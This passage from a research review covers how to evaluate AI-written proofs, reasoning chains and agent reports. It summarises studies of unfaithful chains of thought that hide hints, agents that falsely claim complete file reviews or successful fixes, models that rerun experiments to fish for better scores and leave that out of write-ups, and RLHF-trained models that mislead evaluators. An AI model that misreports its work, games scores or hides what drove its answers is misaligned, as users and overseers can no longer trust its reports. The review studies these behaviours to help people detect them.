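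Splitting a proof into steps may help more than repeating the same check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's judgment of whole proofs with a checker that audits each step and every outside theorem. When judging whole proofs, GPT-5.4 missed the embedded flaws and raised pedantic objections to valid proofs. The step checker found the flaw in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. One of the three valid proofs it rejected was arguably a fair rejection, because the proof divided by numbers that the stated definition allowed to be zero, relying on a convention that experts take for granted. The sample of 21 proofs is too small to give precise rates.

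Human verdicts are also an unreliable standard for research mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), people who marked the same research-level answers agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Some disagreements arose because one marker didn't know that a theorem the model had cited exists. In such a case, a model grader trained on more of the literature could be right, and the benchmark would count it as wrong.

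### Length, position and self-preference

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, name three known biases of model judges: they favour long answers, are influenced by the order of the answers, and prefer their own writing.

Evidence on how length affects proof grading is mostly indirect. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had both human experts and a model grade proofs that five models wrote for 11 graduate-level graph theory problems. The grading model disagreed with the experts most on verbose or nearly complete proofs. But the experts also disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.83, and 11 problems is a very small sample. On formatting, Gonzalez and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher marks to proofs dense with LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas. The correlations were about 0.17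 and 0.16, so LaTeX density explains only about 3% of the variation in marks. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

The order of the answers matters only when a judge compares two of them, as with the pairs of research proposals in *TASTE*, so it doesn't affect a judge that marks one proof at a time. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and either average the results or discard verdicts that change with the order.

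The findings on self-preference seem to conflict. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, every model but one judged its own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. Yet Gonzalez and colleagues found that graders raised the marks of models from the same family by at most 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, after adjusting for proof quality. One possible explanation is that a model repeats its errors when grading. If it misapplied a theorem in a proof, it would accept the same mistake as a grader, even without favoring its own style. Telling the model to be impartial wouldn't fix this, but using a grader from another developer might. Ospanov and colleagues took a related precaution by excluding Claude Opus 4.6 from their tests, because it had written their additional synthetic solutions.

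More detailed instructions don't always change how a model grades. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric, with instructions to penalise the use of advanced theorems that a student hadn't derived. The correlation between its marks and the experts' only fell from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts hadn't used that rubric, so the correlation wouldn't necessarily have risen, but the model's marks also fell very little.

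Petrov and colleagues wanted to compare the style of proofs. They compared two proofs only when both were correct, because models often produce elegant but wrong proofs when they can't solve a problem. They also chose problems with known final answers, which left the grader less to decide. On 200 solutions, their inexpensive correctness filter was right 93.5% of the time, judged against GPT-5.4's verdicts with disagreements resolved by hand. Most of their quality measures, such as conciseness, were only weakly related to how often a model was right.

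### Forecasts written by models

When a model marks the reasoning behind a forecast, its marks can be checked against the outcome without human markers. Prophet Arena, a 2025 benchmark, would allow this check because language models forecast real events in it before they happen. The nearest evidence from human forecasters is GPT-4o's scoring of their reasoning patterns. Its scores correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts when GPT-4o also saw the probabilities.

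That figure may be too optimistic for rationales written by models. GPT-4o's scores were mostly useful for spotting weak rationales, and a current model can probably write a balanced paragraph in support of a poor forecast. A judge model may also give higher marks to forecasts close to its own. Those marks could track accuracy quite well if the judge is a decent forecaster, but they would reveal little about the quality of the reasoning. To separate the judge's forecasting skill from its assessment of the reasoning, a researcher could ask for its own forecast first, then test whether its marks still predict accuracy after controlling for the distance between its forecast and the one it is judging.

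### What Lean settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a small trusted program checks that each step follows. Writers can leave gaps by marking a step as unproved or assuming an extra axiom, but software can list these gaps. Once Lean has accepted a complete proof, the length and style of the argument no longer matter. As Sorani and colleagues explain, a person then needs to inspect only the definitions, the axioms and the statement of the theorem.

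Checking that a Lean statement matches the original still requires judgment. In *ProofPatch* (2026), two Lean versions of a textbook exercise let *n* be any natural number. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and both statements are false when *n* is zero, but people had labelled them faithful to the original. A mistake can also make a theorem too easy, in which case Lean will correctly accept a proof that doesn't establish the original theorem.

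Translation errors of this kind can be common among apparent successes. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) had models translate competition problems into Lean and a small model try to prove them. Of the statements with an accepted proof, 12.4% didn't match the original problem. The share was 9.6% on the easier MATH problems, but 75% on the 2024 AIME, a hard US contest, and 87.5% on the 2025 AIME. The two AIME percentages are rough because very few of those statements had accepted proofs. The pattern is plausible, since a weak prover seldom solves a hard problem but can often prove a mistranslation that happens to be trivial, so most of its accepted proofs on hard problems will be of mistranslated statements.

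Developers can ask another model to compare the formal statement with the original. *Magenta* (2026) uses such a judge, on the assumption that checking a translation is easier than producing one. In *ProofPatch*, a model judge assessed 84.5% of statements correctly and caught 87% of the unfaithful ones. But only about half of the graduate-level statements it flagged were unfaithful. A formal proof can therefore reduce what the reader must check from a whole argument to a few lines, but a fallible grader may still have to judge those lines.

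A rejection from Lean is harder to interpret than an acceptance. *Magenta* points out that the mathematics may be wrong, or the argument may be correct but badly coded in Lean.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal proof. Readers of the rest had only the written argument. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, and it revised another fourteen within days, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The proof checker Lean would have rejected any proof that depended on a wrong sign.

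Liu also describes OSVerify, a checker in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them. The first agent can flag anything doubtful, which reduces missed errors, and the second removes false alarms. Using GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Three other systems found no errors in a number theory paper over 12 rounds of review, and OSVerify then found one using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than one of those systems used. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and chose these cases to illustrate it, so they don't give its success rate. But they do show that even repeated clean reports from a strong model are weak evidence that a long proof has no errors.

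Formal code didn't settle every dispute either. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. The proof concerns a version of the equations with an added outside force. Critics disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. They could do this without reading most of the code, because they were disputing what OpenAI had proved, not whether the proof was valid.

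## What a model's written reasoning reveals about its answer

Most current language models write a chain of thought, meaning their intermediate working, before they answer. It gives a reader more evidence than a finished proof or rationale does. When a model attempts the same question several times, the shorter attempts and those with fewer abandoned ideas are more often right. But a chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer. In a 2026 test of 12 models, planted hints changed thousands of answers, and in about 30% of these cases the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint. AI agents' reports on finished work also often overstate what the agents did.

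### Hard questions and long answers

Models tend to write more about harder questions. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.50 between the length of Gemini 3's reasoning and how much people disagreed about the likelihood of the same conclusions. But in *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching maps to street views, two fine-tuned Qwen models wrote roughly the same amount on easy and hard examples.

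Pooling different questions is risky because hard questions produce both long reasoning and mistakes. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones on three datasets, but we would expect that even if length were unrelated to correctness on any single question.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues removed the effect of difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. For *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), they had ten models make 16 attempts at each of 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 advanced science questions. They then calculated

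$$r = \text{corr}\left(L_{qi} - \bar{L}_q,\; c_{qi} - \bar{c}_q\right)$$

where $L_{qi}$ is the length of attempt $i$ at question $q$, $c_{qi}$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, and the bars mark the averages for that question. Shorter attempts were more often right for most of the models, especially on hard mathematics questions.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compares attempts at the same question. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest for attempts whose length was close to the average for correct attempts, or slightly below it. Much shorter and much longer attempts were less accurate. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

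In human data, the two kinds of comparison can even give opposite results. Wang (2026) reanalysed attempts at a set of visual puzzles in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. People took longer on the puzzles they more often got wrong, but on any given puzzle, those who solved it spent about 27% longer than those who failed. The two effects nearly cancelled, so a pooled comparison showed almost no difference in time between right and wrong answers.

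For the models, failed attempts at the same puzzle were longer than successful ones. Wang suggests that people often give up when they are stuck, while models keep going. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so this comparison is between models and is weaker evidence than Feng and colleagues' repeated attempts. On a second task, which tested relational reasoning, the models' successful attempts were longer or shorter than their failures depending on whether Wang analysed the models' data separately or together with the human data. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on that task.

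The length of the reasoning is also a weak guide by itself to whether the answer is right. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) reports relatively low accuracy for classifiers that used only length.

### Abandoned ideas and late changes of mind

Feng and colleagues thought that length might be a proxy for the time a model spends on ideas that lead nowhere. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain of thought into a diagram of its steps and mark the steps in abandoned attempts. If a solution has 16 steps and four of them try a substitution that the model later drops, its failed-step fraction is 0.25.

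A lower fraction was associated with correct answers in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. The share of text spent checking earlier work was less consistently related to correctness. More checking was associated with wrong answers in most models, but with correct answers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did mathematics, so a reader who always treats checking as a sign of error would misjudge some models.

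The failed-step fraction was also useful for choosing an answer. When Feng and colleagues generated 64 attempts at each problem from a 2025 mathematics contest, picking the attempt with the lowest fraction beat picking at random by roughly 5–13%. Choosing among finished attempts shows only that the fraction predicts success, although they call the result causal evidence. Random choice is also a weak baseline, and they didn't compare their method with taking the most common of the 64 answers, which needs no diagrams.

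A second experiment changed the reasoning itself. The researchers took attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off after an abandoned idea, and had the model continue from there, first with the abandoned idea left in and then with it deleted. Deleting the last abandoned idea raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 9.7% to 23.8%. Replacing it with a short summary worked almost as well.

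They conclude that models continue to be misled by ideas they have dropped. That is plausible, but the experiment may exaggerate the effect. It used only failed attempts, so deleting almost any part would bring the model closer to a fresh start, which does better on average than continuing an attempt already known to fail. A fairer test would also delete equally long stretches of ordinary reasoning, which this experiment did not do.

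The timing of reversals, where the model retracts or redoes something, may matter too. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, examined 6,000 attempts by a small Qwen model at 60 contest problems. Nearly all the attempts contained at least one reversal, including at least 93% of the successful ones. Successful and unsuccessful attempts differed more clearly near the end. On the 2024 problems, reversals made up 4–5% of the passages in the last twentieth of successful attempts and 21–25% in the last twentieth of unsuccessful ones.

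It makes sense that a model still revising its reasoning near the end often hasn't found the answer. But these figures pool all the problems, so some of the gap probably comes from differences in difficulty. Discarding every attempt longer than 12,000 words also raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 73% to 81%, but it removed 30% of the attempts. Such a limit will tend to discard attempts at hard problems along with bad attempts.

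### Hedging

Models' reasoning tends to contain more hedging when it is wrong, whereas hedging had no consistent relationship with accuracy among human forecasters. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that wrong answers contained more words such as "alternatively" and "however" for their length. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), "I think", "might" and "could" were more common in wrong reasoning.

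Wang's comparison is the most careful because it adjusts for the puzzle, the model and the length of the text. Failed attempts at the visual puzzles contained 0.43 more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than successful ones. Failed attempts at the relational problems instead contained more repetition.

The difference from forecasters may arise because people usually write a rationale after they have made up their minds, while a "wait" in a chain of thought tends to appear where the model runs into trouble. If so, training a model to sound more decisive might weaken this signal by removing the hedges without correcting the mistakes.

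### Signals that the text leaves out

Some signals of a model's reliability aren't in its prose, such as the probability it assigns to its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), confidence taken from the models matched their accuracy much better than the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. The explanations evidently left out information the models had about when they were likely to be wrong.

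Writing out the reasoning can also make such signals less useful, though not always. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) tests seven automatic signals that an answer is made up, some based on the model's internal calculations and others on comparing its answers with each other. It measures each by expected calibration error, the average gap between the confidence a signal implies and the share of answers that are right. When a Llama model reasoned step by step, all seven got worse on one version of a standard test, but only three did on another version.

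These are older models, and none of the studies compares internal confidence with the failed-step fraction on the same answers. That comparison would show how much a reader loses by having only the text.

### Reasons that come after the decision

A reader who treats a chain of thought as an explanation assumes that it faithfully reflects what produced the answer. Many researchers make this assumption. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model.

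Psychologists have long known that people can misreport the reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position had influenced them.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. In the other cases, they often explained why they had preferred a face they hadn't chosen.

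Developers sometimes produce after-the-fact reasoning deliberately. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimeOmni-o1*, needed examples of reasoning to train a forecasting model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write them while it could see what had actually happened, and told it not to cite any future values. Human reviewers passed 97.7% of the forecasting examples they checked for factual errors and contradictions with the data or the answer. A rationale can pass that check even when its writer already knew the outcome.

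### The hint test

Nobody can read a model's real reasons directly, so researchers introduce a known influence on its answer and check whether that influence appears in its written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, which changed the models' answers but never appeared in their reasoning.

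Lanham and colleagues took a different approach in the same year, cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. The models could often still reach the right answer, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), so the written steps can't always have been necessary.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the version of the hint test that is now common:

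1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues had measured rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions. Their rates ranged from 40% to 90%, the overall rate was 70%, and larger models weren't noticeably more faithful.

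Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the other, any telling phrase counted as an acknowledgment, and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases.

| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's verdict | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
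| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result for the professor hint depends heavily on the definition. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude judged that it didn't present the answer as based on the professor's opinion. A model might mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. A reader would still know that the hint was there, which Turpin and colleagues' models didn't reveal.

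The low figure for the model's supposed earlier choice should also be read with care, because some of those answers may have changed by chance. Suppose that adding any text to a question makes a model switch answers at random 6% of the time, and that a third of these switches land on the hinted answer. That would produce about 120 chance switches to the hinted answer for each type of hint, which is 18% of the changed answers in the first row but only 4% in the last. The hint's content would not have caused these switches, so we wouldn't expect the written reasoning to mention it.

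Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice the earlier 39%. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. So the rates are useful for comparing models within a study, but not for estimating how often a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

They also come only from hints that point to wrong answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, written reasoning is least likely to disclose a hint when the hint is helpful, and readers will tend to think the model worked out something it was told.

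Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it on ordinary questions, for instance by asking two questions that can't both be answered yes. If a model says yes to both, with a different argument each time, at least one answer didn't come from sound reasoning. Models trained to reason at length did better on these tests but were still not fully faithful.

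Many users see only the final answer and its short explanation. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of hints in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it, and the study doesn't show that models omit hints more often than other considerations of similar importance. But the practical effect is the same for users who never see the chain of thought.

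Internal signals again do at least as well as the text. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model wrote anything, the probes were already as accurate as a language model that read the entire chain of thought, and they were more accurate once the model had finished writing.

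### Tasks that are too hard to do without writing

The hints in these tests are very easy to use. A model can understand that a professor favours option A without writing anything down. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that reasoning should reveal more when the model needs to write it out to reach an answer.

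METR gave three models math problems they had failed in all ten earlier tries, along with clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to a puzzle that took several steps to decode. The problems had no multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

METR then judged the reasoning by two standards. Strict faithfulness requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue. A model can also meet the relaxed standard by showing every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 and 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This fails the strict standard because the model invented a dream instead of acknowledging the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the whole calculation.

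The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on hard clues. But METR found only three possible failures by the relaxed standard in 21,272 attempts where the clue was too hard to use without writing out reasoning.

METR built a detector from OpenAI's o3, which was given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clues were very easy. So a reader may be able to tell that an answer came from something other than honest problem-solving, even if the written reasoning never mentions it.

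The test was easier than it might look because the attempts with clues were on problems the model couldn't solve on its own, while the others were on problems it could. A correct answer after failed algebra is therefore reason enough to suspect that the model used a clue. False alarms would also be a problem in ordinary use. If one attempt in a hundred used a clue, only about one in five flagged attempts would actually have used one.

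METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more. Models can sometimes evade people or programs that read their reasoning, though METR's results held up against modest attempts to make them do so. A stronger model may also be able to use a clue without writing out the steps an older one needed, so these results would need to be repeated on current models.

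### Reports of work that wasn't done

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task with tools such as a code editor, often finishes with a report on what it did. A reader can check this report more directly than a chain of thought, because the agent's software records every file the agent opened and every command it ran.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of proofs. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though all the files would have fit in its working memory. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it. In 53% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 28% it didn't mention that it had left files unopened.

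Agents made 409 false claims of a complete review, and opened every file in only 366 runs. Even if the agents in all 366 runs claimed a complete review, fewer than half of such claims would have been true. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Models differed in how they misled. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 always addressed the question, but what it wrote was false in 59% of its incomplete runs. Checking only for false statements would have made Grok-4.6 look much more reliable than it was.

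A research write-up can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both fell far short, and both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores. In its working, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

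Both write-ups also described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those methods. A reviewer who saw only the write-up could have followed every step and still been misled. The chain of thought in these cases was much less misleading than the finished text, which is a good reason to keep it.

Ordinary users face the same problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a larger study of 20,574 coding sessions, in which most conflicts between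 agents and developers wasted effort and reduced trust but did no lasting damage.

In one case described by Yang and colleagues, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment.

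Yang and colleagues also built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra guidance on the kinds of false claim they had found. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to sound and unsound reports, about 13 points more than the same model given a one-line request. Both versions could compare the report with the agent's records. A reader with only the report would have had little chance of spotting the false claim in the database case, because the agent had changed the code and gave a sensible explanation of why the change should work.

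## Explanations that persuade readers when they are wrong

Readers who have only an explanation can still look for faults in it. In an experiment with 800 people, about two-thirds noticed planted contradictions and invented details, but only 39% noticed missing steps. Writers can learn to exploit what readers miss. When researchers trained small language models to win human approval, people accepted far more of the models' wrong answers, even though the models were no more accurate. Training that instead penalised convincing wrong answers kept solutions easy to judge, but it needed problems with known answers.

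### Missing steps are the hardest to notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 US workers through Mechanical Turk for *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the original reasoning, and two people checked that it had no faults.

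The researchers left some of the reasoning unchanged and introduced one fault into the rest. They either removed a sentence that the verdict depended on, rewrote a sentence so that it contradicted another, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

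| | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About one reader in six reported an error in reasoning that had none, so some of the reports about flawed reasoning were probably lucky guesses. If readers who noticed nothing still reported an error 15.5% of the time, only about 28% noticed the missing step, compared with 63% who noticed contradictions and 60% who noticed invented details.

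A missing step is harder to point out than a contradiction because readers have no sentence to point to. But some omissions may be harmless, since readers may find a premise too obvious to need stating and supply it themselves, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Failing to report an omission therefore doesn't always mean that a reader was fooled.

It's hard to say whether readers in other settings would do better or worse. They might catch fewer errors in ordinary reading, where nobody asks them directly whether there is one, as the study did. But the study's participants were paid online workers judging moral questions, where there is no calculation to redo. Experts reading in their own field might catch more, although journal reviewers missed most of the errors that editors planted in manuscripts.

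### Agreeing with the verdict

Readers who missed a planted fault gave the flawed reasoning 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost as high as the ratings other readers gave clean reasoning. Readers who reported an error gave 3.30 and 1.99. Across all the reasoning, reporting an error correlated at -0.29 with agreement and -0.45 with trust.

These correlations don't show that agreement makes people careless, because everyone answered the question about errors first, and people who have just reported an error may feel obliged to give low ratings afterwards. The verdicts provide a better test because the researchers varied them. Half matched the scenario's label in its source collection, and half were the opposite. The table gives the share of readers who reported an error.

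| | Verdict matches the label | Verdict is the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean reasoning | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Readers reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. The gap in reported errors between contradictory and sound reasoning was 51 points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. For reasoning with missing steps, the gap was 27 points with right verdicts and 21 with wrong ones. So wrong verdicts did not clearly make readers better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

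When the verdict was right, readers were about 14 times as likely to report an error in contradictory reasoning as in clean reasoning, but only 3 times as likely when it was wrong. The 14 is very rough because it depends on a 4% figure that represents only about four people. An objection from someone who dislikes the conclusion is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the same objection from someone who likes it.

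Reasoning that seems clean may still contain a flaw if it supports a wrong verdict. A reader can reasonably suspect one when an argument leads to a conclusion that most people reject. The labels are also majority opinions about morality, so "wrong" here means only that the verdict disagrees with the majority.

### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied the tone at random, hedging some of the reasoning with words like "might" and "perhaps" and making some of it more confident with words like "definitely" and "clear". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust.

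These averages seem to include the clean reasoning, since flawed reasoning alone averages about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which readers already tended to overlook.

Training a model to sound decisive could therefore remove hedges that might have warned readers of a wrong answer, and also make them less watchful.

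### Models miss the same gaps

Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models caught 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details, but only 30–68% of missing steps. Repeating the check five times per item in a smaller test didn't solve the problem. The checker found every contradiction on every attempt, but only 42% of the missing steps even once.

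Changing the prompt helped much more. When the prompt asked generally for errors, models found 31% of the missing steps. When it described the kinds of fault to look for, they found 79%, and the rate of false alarms on clean reasoning stayed at 20%. A prompt that focused on missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the models also objected to half of the clean reasoning.

The low detection rates partly reflect what the researchers asked people to do. People might find more missing steps if they were told to look for unstated premises, but the study didn't test this.

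Omissions, the fault that readers are worst at noticing, were also the most common fault in explanations that the six models wrote themselves, so readers can expect to meet them often. A model did most of the classifying, though human checkers agreed with it on 92% of a sample.

### Length and irrelevant detail

An explanation can also persuade by being long. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* reports that longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Readers showed the same preference for the padded peer reviews at NeurIPS 2022 and the long forecasting tips in the ACE tournament.

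Technical detail can also make a bad explanation more persuasive. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant statements about the brain added. Non-experts found explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience, and the effect was larger for bad explanations. Neuroscience experts didn't share this preference, presumably because they could tell that the additions explained nothing.

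Readers may rely more on surface features as a task gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators paid more attention to surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass. They also often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the marking forms between rounds, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the harder tasks.

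### Forecasters judged on their process

Readers' weaknesses matter more when writers have a reason to exploit them. The ACE forecasters judged on their process, who pleased readers more but forecast worse than those judged on accuracy, were part of a larger experiment. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to spend ten months accountable for their process, their accuracy, both, or neither (the control group).

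Making forecasters answer for their process changed how they wrote much more than how well they forecast. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues estimate that it added about 21 words to a rationale, in a season when untrained people working alone averaged 28. It improved accuracy by only 0.04 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.09 for training in probability.

Chang and colleagues found that holding people accountable for outcomes helped their judgment in the long run, although earlier researchers had warned that it tends to make judgment worse. The effect probably depends on the task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by one of the tournament's organisers, reports that accountability generally didn't improve performance on politically charged tasks or those with a lot of randomness, and sometimes made it worse.

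People can also learn the style readers like without being rewarded for it. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues fitted a model of readers' ratings in which the three largest positive weights were for length, reliance on facts, and use of easily accessible news or data. The tournament's training in probability raised all three among newcomers but did not clearly make the newcomers more accurate.

### How a reward weakens a cue

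A cue can predict accuracy well when people aren't trying to display it, but lose much of its value once readers reward it. Suppose 100 careful forecasters and 100 careless ones each write one rationale. Without a reward, 60 of the careful forecasters and 20 of the careless ones cite a past frequency. When the organisers offer extra marks for citing one, the numbers rise to 90 and 80.

| | Before the reward | After the reward |
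| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful forecasters who cite a frequency | 60 | 90 |
| Careless forecasters who cite a frequency | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that a rationale with a frequency is from a careful forecaster | 75% | 53% |
| Chance that a rationale without one is from a careful forecaster | 33% | 33% |
| Share of rationales without a frequency | 60% | 15% |

After the reward, the reader learns almost nothing from seeing a past frequency. With these numbers, a missing frequency is as strong a warning as before, but only 15% of rationales now lack one. The correlation between citing a frequency and being careful falls from 0.41 to 0.14. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people treat it as a target.

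The damage depends on how evenly writers respond. If everyone in a group added 21 words, ranking them by how much they wrote would work no better or worse than before. A reader loses information when some writers try harder than others to please, or when only some have a reason to. The tournament's readers faced the second problem when they compared tips from the process and accuracy groups.

Some cues, unlike an extra paragraph, require work that may improve the forecast. To cite a correct count of past missile launches, for example, someone has to find the count. Rewarding such a cue could make people better forecasters, even as it makes the cue less useful for distinguishing good forecasters from bad ones. The trained newcomers are a reason to be cautious about this, though.

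### Models trained for approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the judges tend to approve of persuasive wrong answers, the language model can get a higher reward by becoming more persuasive instead of more accurate.

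Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They used two tasks in which they knew the right answers:

- **Reading questions.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
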